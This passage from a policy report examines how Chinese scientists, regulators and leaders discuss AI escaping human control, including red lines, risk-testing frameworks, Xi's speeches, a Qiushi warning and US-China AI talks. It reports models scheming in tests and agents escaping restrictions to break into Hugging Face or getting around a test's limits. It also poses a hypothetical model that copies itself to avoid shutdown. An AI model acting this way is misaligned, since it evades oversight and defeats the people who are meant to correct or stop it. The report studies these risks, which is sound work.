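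- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross a line. They also proposed requiring countries to meet common standards to sell AI abroad. The IDAIS statement gives no numerical test for words such as "unduly" and "substantially", and the signatories accepted that researchers would still have to make the lines measurable.

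The first red line has become awkward for Zhipu. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed it in 2024, and two years later the company announced "fully self-training" models. Zhipu could say it is complying because its managers approve the training and people inspect samples of the data. But if that is enough, the red line permits almost any amount of self-improvement that someone at the company has approved.

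The subject had changed by the time of the London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in both languages. The statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists, whom the signatories expected to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Loss of control appears near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead. The change need not mean that Yao and Zhang had become less worried about loss of control, since governments that distrust each other may find it easier to cooperate against hackers who threaten them both.

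### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released a shorter and more radical statement. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

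The Chinese signatories of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement include Yao and Zhang Yaqin, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, and Zhipu's Zhang Peng. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight leading AI companies, and Zhang Peng is the only one of their chief executives who signed. A few current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business did.

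Zhang Peng's signature is surprising, because his company, Zhipu, says it does research on superintelligence. Signing is compatible with that research if Zhipu stops at AGI or waits for the scientific agreement that the statement requires. But he risked little by signing, because no government was close to imposing a prohibition.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, have written a framework that turns the idea of red lines into a procedure for developers. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines mark early signs of danger. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should stop developing or using it until they have reduced the risk.

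The zone depends on where the model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. A model that can copy itself is less dangerous on a sealed laboratory machine than in a company's cloud account with permission to rent more servers.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the procedure to 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Eight of the models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

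| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most |
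| Fraud by groups of agents | No zone given |

The results on deception give Yao's prediction some support, since the models that reached the yellow zone were built to reason at length. In its test on AI research, the laboratory checked whether a model would appear to follow its developers' goal while secretly pursuing another. It did not check whether the model could speed up AI research, so a model could pass and still contribute to an intelligence explosion.

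The laboratory also tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which were not their developers' most capable models at the time. The finding on hacking soon went out of date. Nine months later, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The February 2026 update to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five of the seven risks and adds harder hacking scenarios. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce the risks. Concordia AI also began publishing regular risk ratings. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026 but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

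Most leading Chinese models are free to download. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published guidance for such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They keep the earlier red and yellow lines but want developers to act on warning signs sooner, because a developer cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it.

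Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The Oxford signatories, including Yao and Zhang Yaqin, wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system. Nobody could do that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded, which is a good argument for including loss of control even without that evidence.

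### The 2024 comparison with the United States

Akash Wasil of Georgetown University and the independent researcher Tim Durgin compared what experts and officials in China and the United States say about extreme risks. For China, they searched in simplified Chinese for *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence") and used the results to find further terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. Durgin translated statements that had no English version. The American material came mainly from policymakers and congressional testimony.

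Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. The clearest difference was that Chinese standards for AI safety also covered political speech, including content that "violates core Socialist values". They also noted that China had not announced a national AI safety institute. China has had one since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

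Wasil and Durgin said that their choice of statements was subjective, that they did not try to be comprehensive, and that they could not see private discussions. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their study therefore shows that such worries exist in both countries, but not that they are equally common.

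The Chinese sample has a further problem. Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese scientists by name (Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin, Fang Binxing and Zhang Bo), all from one website, Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety. The quotations may be accurate, but Concordia AI, which runs the site and wants more attention to AI safety, had already selected them.

### Who disagrees?

Some Chinese scientists have thought the subject premature. Wu and colleagues reported in 2017 that Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University saw research at the time as mainly about "weak AI", meaning systems for particular tasks. Zhang Changshui of Tsinghua pointed out that even weak AI faced basic difficulties, such as methods that nobody could interpret. They were right about the AI of 2017, but their remarks are a poor guide to what they think of today's systems. Zhang Changshui's example can also support the warnings, because people will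 struggle to control a powerful system they can't interpret.

Zhu Songchun of BIGAI told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that most company people who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise money and attract attention, according to a transcript from Geopolitechs. If he is right, warnings that treat the companies' claims as forecasts are exaggerated. But he was criticizing the companies' approach, not claiming that AGI would be harmless. His own group wants independent systems to restrict what an AGI can do.

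Philosophers and social scientists have also joined the debate. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University reports in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026) that some scholars dismiss superintelligence as new industry rhetoric or entertainment. He accepts that media stories about it can do harm, but thinks dwelling on them distracts from the deeper question of what superintelligence would mean for human existence. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang also finds that philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists disagree about what kind of problem superintelligence is and describe the danger in different terms.

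### How representative are the signatories?

Few Chinese scientists warn about superintelligence. In May 2023, more than 370 experts and industry figures signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified three Chinese signatories: Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University.

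The IDAIS lists are longer but come from a small group of people. Across the first four meetings, 25 people based in mainland China signed, 11 of them more than once. Almost half of the 25 came from Tsinghua, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several, including Fu Ying and Xue Lan, are specialists in diplomacy or public policy, not AI scientists. Nobody signed as an employee of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot.

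Researchers who haven't signed don't necessarily disagree with the warnings. IDAIS is a series of small meetings, and most Chinese researchers never had the chance to sign. An employee of a Chinese company may also have good reasons to avoid an American petition, whatever they think of superintelligence. More people may share the worry than have signed, since most respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey saw strong AI as a risk to human existence.

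Support for strong measures also extends beyond the signatories' field. In late 2025, a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should have the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The signatories' positions give them more influence than such a small group would usually have. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan are among the leaders of CnAISDA, and IDAIS participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. But this access doesn't mean the government agrees with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions of AI, and that economic growth is the government's more immediate priority.

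## What have Chinese leaders and state media said about losing control of AI?

Chinese regulators have treated loss of control as a possible future danger since 2024. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said in a major speech that AI must always stay under human control, and in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival. In these statements, none of them asked Chinese companies to slow down. When the head of Anthropic proposed a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering".

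### What leaders meant by "controllable"

Senior Party leaders have said for years that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2024 that they mostly meant national security and state control over the technology, not the technical safety of AI systems. A government can get that kind of control by replacing the foreign chips and software in a power station, even if nobody understands the AI that runs on the replacements.

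Carnegie found the first hint of concern about losing control of AI in ethical norms issued in September 2021 by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Under the norms, people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. Two years later, in a speech that MIRI quotes, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

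In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement limits what people may hand over to AI but does not address an AI that takes control without anyone's permission.

### The national safety framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, was the first national regulator to describe in detail an AI that humans could lose control of. It works through a technical standards committee called TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC arranged the release of the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and keeps its influence through annual updates. The framework is non-binding guidance.

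The 2024 version says nobody can rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In September 2025 the drafters added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Such a leap is close to an intelligence explosion, and it would make regulation much harder. Testing a model every six months should reveal trouble in advance if the model improves slowly, but a sudden leap would make the latest results out of date.

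The 2025 version also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website says the principle is meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentions the possibility of AI "breaking loose". The regulator therefore published a warning about human survival before *Qiushi* did.

Another update to the framework came out in September 2026. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026), a newsletter from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, says the latest framework recognises both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

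The CAC has been more specific about agents. In May 2026 it and other departments issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and saying that users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This is more modest than the framework's scenario, since it would presumably cover an office agent that keeps paying invoices after someone has told it to stop.

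### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 with questions for humanity, including how to get along with thinking machines, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). In the second of his four main points, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He also told countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

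In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, noted that Xi's speech referred to loss of control (失控, *shikong*). He had raised it in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, but she knows of no earlier case where he applied it to AI. The English text of his second point, printed in the Oman Observer, does not contain the term and says only that AI should be a "trusted tool" and stay under human control.

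A commentary on the speech by the state news agency Xinhua kept most of Xi's sentence about risk but replaced "always under human control" with the old formula "safe and controllable" (安全可控). The commentator apparently saw no important difference between the two, so the choice of phrase may matter less than it seems.

Arcesati found a better clue in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks presumably come from the system itself, such as a model deceiving its testers, and secondary risks from how people use it, such as a criminal cloning someone's voice. Xi gave no examples in the passage, and Arcesati was not sure that China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. She thought an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving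 people's judgement and power. On that view, even a perfectly obedient AI could be a problem, for instance if judges stopped thinking about sentencing because a program always suggested a sentence.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the position of the passage was significant. Leaders used to leave AI safety until the end of their remarks or mention it in a list, but Xi made it prominent here and at a national science conference a few days earlier. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. When the models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as somebody else's problem. Her explanation fits the leaders better than the regulators, who in 2024 were already describing AI that seeks power.

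Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. But Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI, which is the hardest kind to recall if something goes wrong.

### September 2026: a proposal and a summit

In early September three researchers at Anthropic warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* reported the warning to Chinese readers in an article that David Cowhig translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. In an editorial the next day, the *Global Times* attacked the essay as a Cold War tactic.

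The newspaper could report the danger calmly because the researchers, unlike Amodei, had asked nothing of China. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press article, that he wanted China to cooperate in slowing down. But he also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

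On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in response to a question about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He was rejecting the terms of Amodei's proposal as well as the warning. Even a government very frightened of losing control of AI might have refused a deal that kept it in second place, so the refusal is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think of the danger.

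Outside observers explained the reaction in similar ways. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty. The article notes that Beijing was releasing its updated risk framework at about the same time. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards.

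The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks the day before Guo spoke, in an outlet linked to the CAC. Lee describes it as unusually comprehensive for China's security services. Chen listed six categories of risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Reuters reports that he also saw a threat to China's critical infrastructure from American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In both examples, people use AI against China and the AI does what they want. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development.

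Xi visited Washington later that month. Before the talks President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The White House then announced two agreements, which Lee summarises:

- a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November;
- a channel through which the two governments can communicate about "SI incidents".

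Xi said during the visit that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. Neither government agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

The incident channel may be the more useful agreement. In July, according to Reuters, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the channel only works if the government whose company caused the accident is willing to admit it.

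The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump had started saying "super intelligence" in place of "AI", so the dialogue could spend all its time on chatbots and deepfakes. On 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This was a polite response to a host, and it didn't commit China to any opinion about AI more capable than people.

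### What the *Qiushi* article claims

The strongest warning is one sentence in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), which appeared in issue 22 of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met again. The article is signed Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pen name, and gives no job or institution.

Qing Yuan makes three claims:

1. Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象).
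2. In the course of an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect.
3. Major risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

The first claim is about the present, while the other two are about what could happen. Qing Yuan gives no example of a model escaping constraint, although the incidents at Hugging Face and in the British test would fit.

The article has three parts, on the challenges of governing AI, the faults of existing institutions, and the remedies. The warning is in the first part, which describes four challenges: AI changes too fast for regulators, its risks cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and societies disagree about values. In the passage on cross-border risks, Qing Yuan lists fake recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, then ends with the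 warning, which he or she calls "more alarming".

Qing Yuan then uses the warning to argue for international cooperation, writing that all these risks spread quickly across borders, so no country can manage them alone. The danger to human survival is the most dramatic of these risks, but the rest of the article hardly returns to it. In the second part, Qing Yuan blames slow negotiations, overlapping forums, weak enforcement and "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

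Qing Yuan's proposals are mild compared with the warning. Countries should share tools for finding risks and flaws, leave companies room to experiment, help developing countries get computing power and training, and set safety red lines, though the article doesn't say where those should be. It repeats Xi's call for AI to remain under human control and says innovation and risk control should advance together.

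Qing Yuan does not ask for a pause, a limit on computing power or a ban on AI that improves itself, and does not use the terms for AGI or superintelligence. Qing Yuan wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. This is a sensible way to build trust between rivals, but it leaves what Qing Yuan considers the most alarming risk until late in the process. If an intelligence explosion came in the next few years, talks might not yet have reached it.

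### How much weight does the article carry?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the sentence the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The CAC's website had published similar language earlier, but Sheehan was comparing *Qiushi* only with other authoritative outlets. *Qiushi* matters more because its readers include Party officials who don't work on AI regulation.

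A more cautious reading is that the article gives the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy. A signed article ranks well below a text by Xi, and the passages Qing Yuan quotes from Xi do not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website ran *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"), which reproduces most of the article's first part, including the warning word for word. The editors are therefore unlikely to have let the warning through by mistake. But *Qiushi* was promoting its own article, so this should not count as a second endorsement.

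Some Chinese readers took the key phrase, 智能爆发, in its looser sense of a burst of progress in AI rather than an "intelligence explosion". The context gives some support to the stronger translation, because Qing Yuan says earlier that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that ordinary tests cannot predict what they will be able to do. But the article never describes AI designing its own successors. The translation affects only the second claim, since under either reading Qing Yuan says AI might acquire the wrong goals and threaten human survival.

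It is hard to know how many other Chinese readers agreed. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". If that is right, a lack of public objections to the article would not mean that people accepted it.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their governments described the discussion of AI differently:

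| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Trump said the two leaders agreed to "do some joint guardrails" | A short official record with little detail |
| Military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people must always be involved | Not in the written record |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent spoke only of military decisions | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

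The wording in the last row comes from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither government had mentioned the military agreement in a written statement. For now, Bessent's word is the only evidence for it. The agreement is plausible because Xi had already accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons, but since it is unwritten, the two armed forces are free to disagree about what "involved" means. For example, an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision, even though the AI has effectively made it.

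Wang reports that the two governments had already agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails in May, when Trump visited Beijing. Six months and two further meetings later, Trump was still describing guardrails as a future plan.

### Fear of AI, or fear for the Party?

These statements have two main possible explanations. Chinese leaders may really be worried that AI could escape human control, or they may be using the subject for other purposes, such as winning influence abroad and protecting the Party's power at home.

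The best evidence of real worry is in documents written for Chinese developers. Two years before Amodei's proposal, the CAC described AI that copies itself and seeks power. Rules on how to stop a misbehaving agent were also probably not written to impress foreign diplomats. Xi's January remarks on loss of control are some evidence too, because he made them to the Politburo rather than to an international audience.

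The evidence that the statements are diplomatic positioning comes mostly from their timing and setting. Xi gave his July speech at a conference where China was launching a new international AI organisation, and Qing Yuan's warning came out just before a summit. Both statements support China's argument that the world should govern AI through the United Nations and other bodies where developing countries have a voice. Lu, who sees a real shift in the leaders' attitude, says it is still unclear whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

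Lee thinks the main Chinese argument over AI is about Party control and speed, while Americans argue about safety and speed. The security ministry and the CAC worry that AI will weaken the Party's command of information and social order, while the economic ministries want people to adopt AI quickly. She thinks the officials and scientists who worry about frontier risks have far less power than either group. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), which introduces a French translation of Chen's essay, Puel also concludes that the Party is mainly worried about its hold on politics.

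Lee is probably right about the order of priorities, but the desire to censor AI and the fear of losing control of it overlap. A party that wants to control everything has a strong reason to fear a machine that nobody can control. The two motives would lead to different decisions only in certain cases, such as when a model refuses every forbidden political question but copies itself to another server when its input shows that engineers plan to shut it down. An official who cared only about censorship would approve that model, but one who feared loss of control would not.

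Officials may also believe in the danger but feel confident they could stop it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. This might work against a system in one Chinese data centre, but it would not work against copies on computers in other countries, and the CAC's own framework includes the possibility of an AI copying itself.

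Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, offers a useful way to test sincerity. Sceptics could say that China builds solar panels and electric cars only because it wants to import less oil and gas. Chan replies that China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel and cement. Energy security alone would not explain those efforts. For AI, the equivalent would be costly actions that neither censorship nor diplomacy can explain:

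| Action | Why it would be good evidence | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making developers test for self-copying and deception before release | These tests do nothing for censorship | Developers may commission outside safety assessments; Lu called the requirements on foundation models modest |
| Holding back a strong Chinese model because it might escape control | It would cost a Chinese company customers and influence | Xi still supports open source; the press has reported possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models |
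| Telling Washington about an accident at a Chinese laboratory | It would be embarrassing | The two governments have agreed to set up a channel |
| Setting a limit on how far AI may improve itself | It would restrict companies such as Zhipu | Qing Yuan's red lines have no content yet |

Even these actions could have other explanations. Arcesati points out that limits on foreign access to Chinese models could be meant to stop know-how leaking abroad. A new requirement to test models before release would also be weak evidence if the tests mostly covered political content.

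Some good evidence may also stay secret. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. The government could be asking companies for such tests, or delaying a model's release after seeing the results, without announcing it. The incident channel would reveal more, because to use it Beijing would have to tell at least one foreign government what went wrong.

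## How and why does Chinese discussion differ from Western discussion?

The biggest difference is among policymakers. Chinese founders and scientists discuss AGI openly, as Americans do, but Chinese officials seldom mention it and talk mostly about what AI can do for the economy. Computing power, industry, politics and distrust of the United States each explain part of the difference. Culture explains less, because official Chinese warnings changed a great deal in 2026 while Chinese culture stayed the same.

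### Five points of comparison

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How often people discuss AGI | Constantly, in companies, universities and government | Often among founders such as Liang Wenfeng, rarely among officials |
| When they expect it | Sam Altman wants AI to build its own successor in 2028 | Liang said in 2024 that AGI could take two, five or ten years |
| What it is for | Dario Amodei has hoped for an American-led world | Wu Yongming wants to create the world's largest industry |
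| How to reach it | Amodei expects AI to write code and do research | Zhang Bo expects AI to learn through robots |
| What could go wrong | Anthropic researchers fear human extinction | Chen Yixin fears fake videos and cyberattacks |

Each of these contrasts has important exceptions. On the first, *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) notes that the two governments have similar views of the stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space. They also agree that AI matters enormously, so Chan finds it puzzling that Beijing seems not to care about a race to AGI.

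In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the discussions differ because AGI has always been "the anchor" for American thinking. When AI solves a big mathematical problem, he says, Americans ask whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the same news without AGI in mind. Sheehan says AI is now the technology that Chinese leaders care about most, so Thompson's heading undersells it by describing it as one of many Chinese technology bets. But those leaders want AI for purposes other than reaching AGI.

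The difference in predicted dates may depend on who gets quoted. Qian contrasts many American executives, who talk about months, with Chinese researchers, who expect much slower progress from robots. But in large surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2023, those who had studied in China or elsewhere in Asia expected machines to overtake people sooner than other respondents did.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* says Amodei thinks America can lead the world only if it beats China to AGI. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this, and says nuclear specialists find it hard to accept. Wu wants AGI for a commercial reason that many American founders would recognise.

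Neither China nor the West has a single theory of how to build AGI. Google DeepMind works on world models, which Qian found to be popular in China, while Zhipu is relying on automated programming.

The two discussions of danger have also moved closer together. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen, the state security minister, did not mention extinction in his September essay. His worries are easy to understand, since researchers in California showed that month how they had used AI to build an attack that could take over an account on WeChat, China's most important app, in seconds. The victim would see only an incoming call from a contact. But Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing in the *Financial Times* in November 2026, describes a Chinese report, also from September, that discusses catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.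 The report has ties to the internet regulator and could pass for an American or European safety memo.

### Sceptics in the West, LessWrong readers in China

Many people in the West reject talk of AGI and doom. Thorbecke, an American columnist, calls Amodei's slogan "pace the frontier" hollow and wants companies to put less effort into building "a machine God". Lee reports that President Trump denounced attempts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. European researchers interviewed about an intelligence explosion described doubts in their own countries similar to those a Chinese professor had met on Weibo.

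Some Chinese engineers follow the American discussion closely. The anonymous engineer afraw interviewed starts the day on X and debates on LessWrong, an English-language forum known for its arguments about AI risk. When ChatGPT came out, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer app, because he found little original there. He still thinks few people in Chinese AI believe in AGI, so access to American arguments has not been enough to spread the belief among his colleagues.

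### The case for practical use

The best-known Chinese case against making AGI the goal comes from Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei. In November 2025, he met coaches and winners from an international programming contest, and a Beijing coach asked him how long AGI would take. According to the minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus*, Ren gave no date but replied that the United States was exploring AGI and superintelligence to learn what it means to be human and what society will become. He said China was studying how to use AI to create value, for instance in unstaffed mines and cement works.

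His argument had three main steps:

- Huawei can plan for the next three to five years. Ren said he did not know what would happen after that.
- Small improvements matter in huge industries. AI makes coal sorting 0.1% more precise, he said, and 0.1% of 4 billion tonnes is 4 million tonnes.
- Technology companies will contribute only 2% of the value that AI creates. The other 98% will come from its use in industries such as steel, mining and healthcare.

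The last step is the weakest. Ren gave no source for the 98%, and even if the figure is right, it isn't an argument against AGI, which would presumably be useful in steelworks too. Huawei also earns money by putting AI into mines and ports.

Ren made a better argument when someone asked about quantum computers. He believes nuclear fusion will eventually work, but nobody would stop building power stations to wait for it. This is a good reason to use today's AI now, but it is also compatible with funding AGI research, just as governments fund fusion. Ren would probably agree, since he told the same audience that universities should seek entirely new ideas and accept failure, while companies turn ideas into products.

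Gong Ke of Nankai University puts more weight on who benefits from AI. Qian reports that Gong thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, according to a Geopolitechs transcript, he said the aim was to move AI "from chat to product to services". That July he talked to Lin and Chen of the *Global Times* about fairer development and the gap between people with and without digital technology.

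Both men's views face a difficulty if AGI arrives anyway. If China could buy or copy it, China might gain more from it than the inventor did, because it would already be used to working with AI. If the United States kept AGI to itself, as it has tried to do with its best chips, China's lead in using weaker systems might not help much.

Dowson Tong of Tencent doubts the idea of AGI itself. He told the Davos panel that people imagine "one big supersystem", whereas companies use different kinds of model for different jobs. Tencent's cloud business sells many such models, but most companies do use AI this way today.

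Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, complained in a CGTN interview transcribed by Geopolitechs that the media have reduced the subject to Americans reaching for the stars with AGI while China does "AI plus". He wants China to pursue AGI, but by his own methods.

### Limited computing power

An explanation of these differences should account for why Chinese officials differ from Americans more than Chinese founders do. It should also fit the changes in 2026, when AGI entered the Five-Year Plan and both Xi Jinping and *Qiushi* warned about AI escaping control.

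Qian sees the chip shortage as one reason Chinese laboratories favour theories of AGI that centre on robots. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said at Davos that her company never had "the luxury to just scale up the compute". She claimed it had matched leading laboratories with 1% of their resources.

But some of these theories are older than the chip shortage. Zhang Bo began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, and Zhu has argued for learning from small amounts of data since 2010. The United States did not impose its broad chip controls until October 2022. DeepSeek has complained about the lack of chips but is still the company most clearly committed to AGI. Ren predicted a surplus of computing power instead of citing a shortage, but Huawei makes AI chips, so he had a reason to sound confident.

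An indirect version of this explanation works better. With fewer chips, Chinese companies had weaker models, which gave officials less to fear. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". This explanation fits the events of 2026 well, because official warnings grew as Chinese models improved and one model, Kimi K3, got around the limits of a safety test. It doesn't explain why officials thinking about the economy showed so little interest in AGI in the first place.

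### A strong manufacturing economy

China's manufacturing sector helps to explain that lack of interest, because a ministry responsible for steel and coal can see the benefit of a more efficient furnace next year. Qian thinks officials who support embodied AI probably have the low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind, rather than robots that improve themselves. She applies the same reasoning to the United States, where plentiful chips and weaker manufacturing make a software route to AGI attractive.

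This passes the first test, since a start-up founder does not have to worry about the labour supply. It does less well on the second, because China was a manufacturing power long before AGI appeared in the 2026 plan. Industrial use and AGI research can also overlap. Hannas and colleagues describe a programme in Wuhan meant to develop general AI by exposing it to the problems of a real city.

### Political limits on speculation

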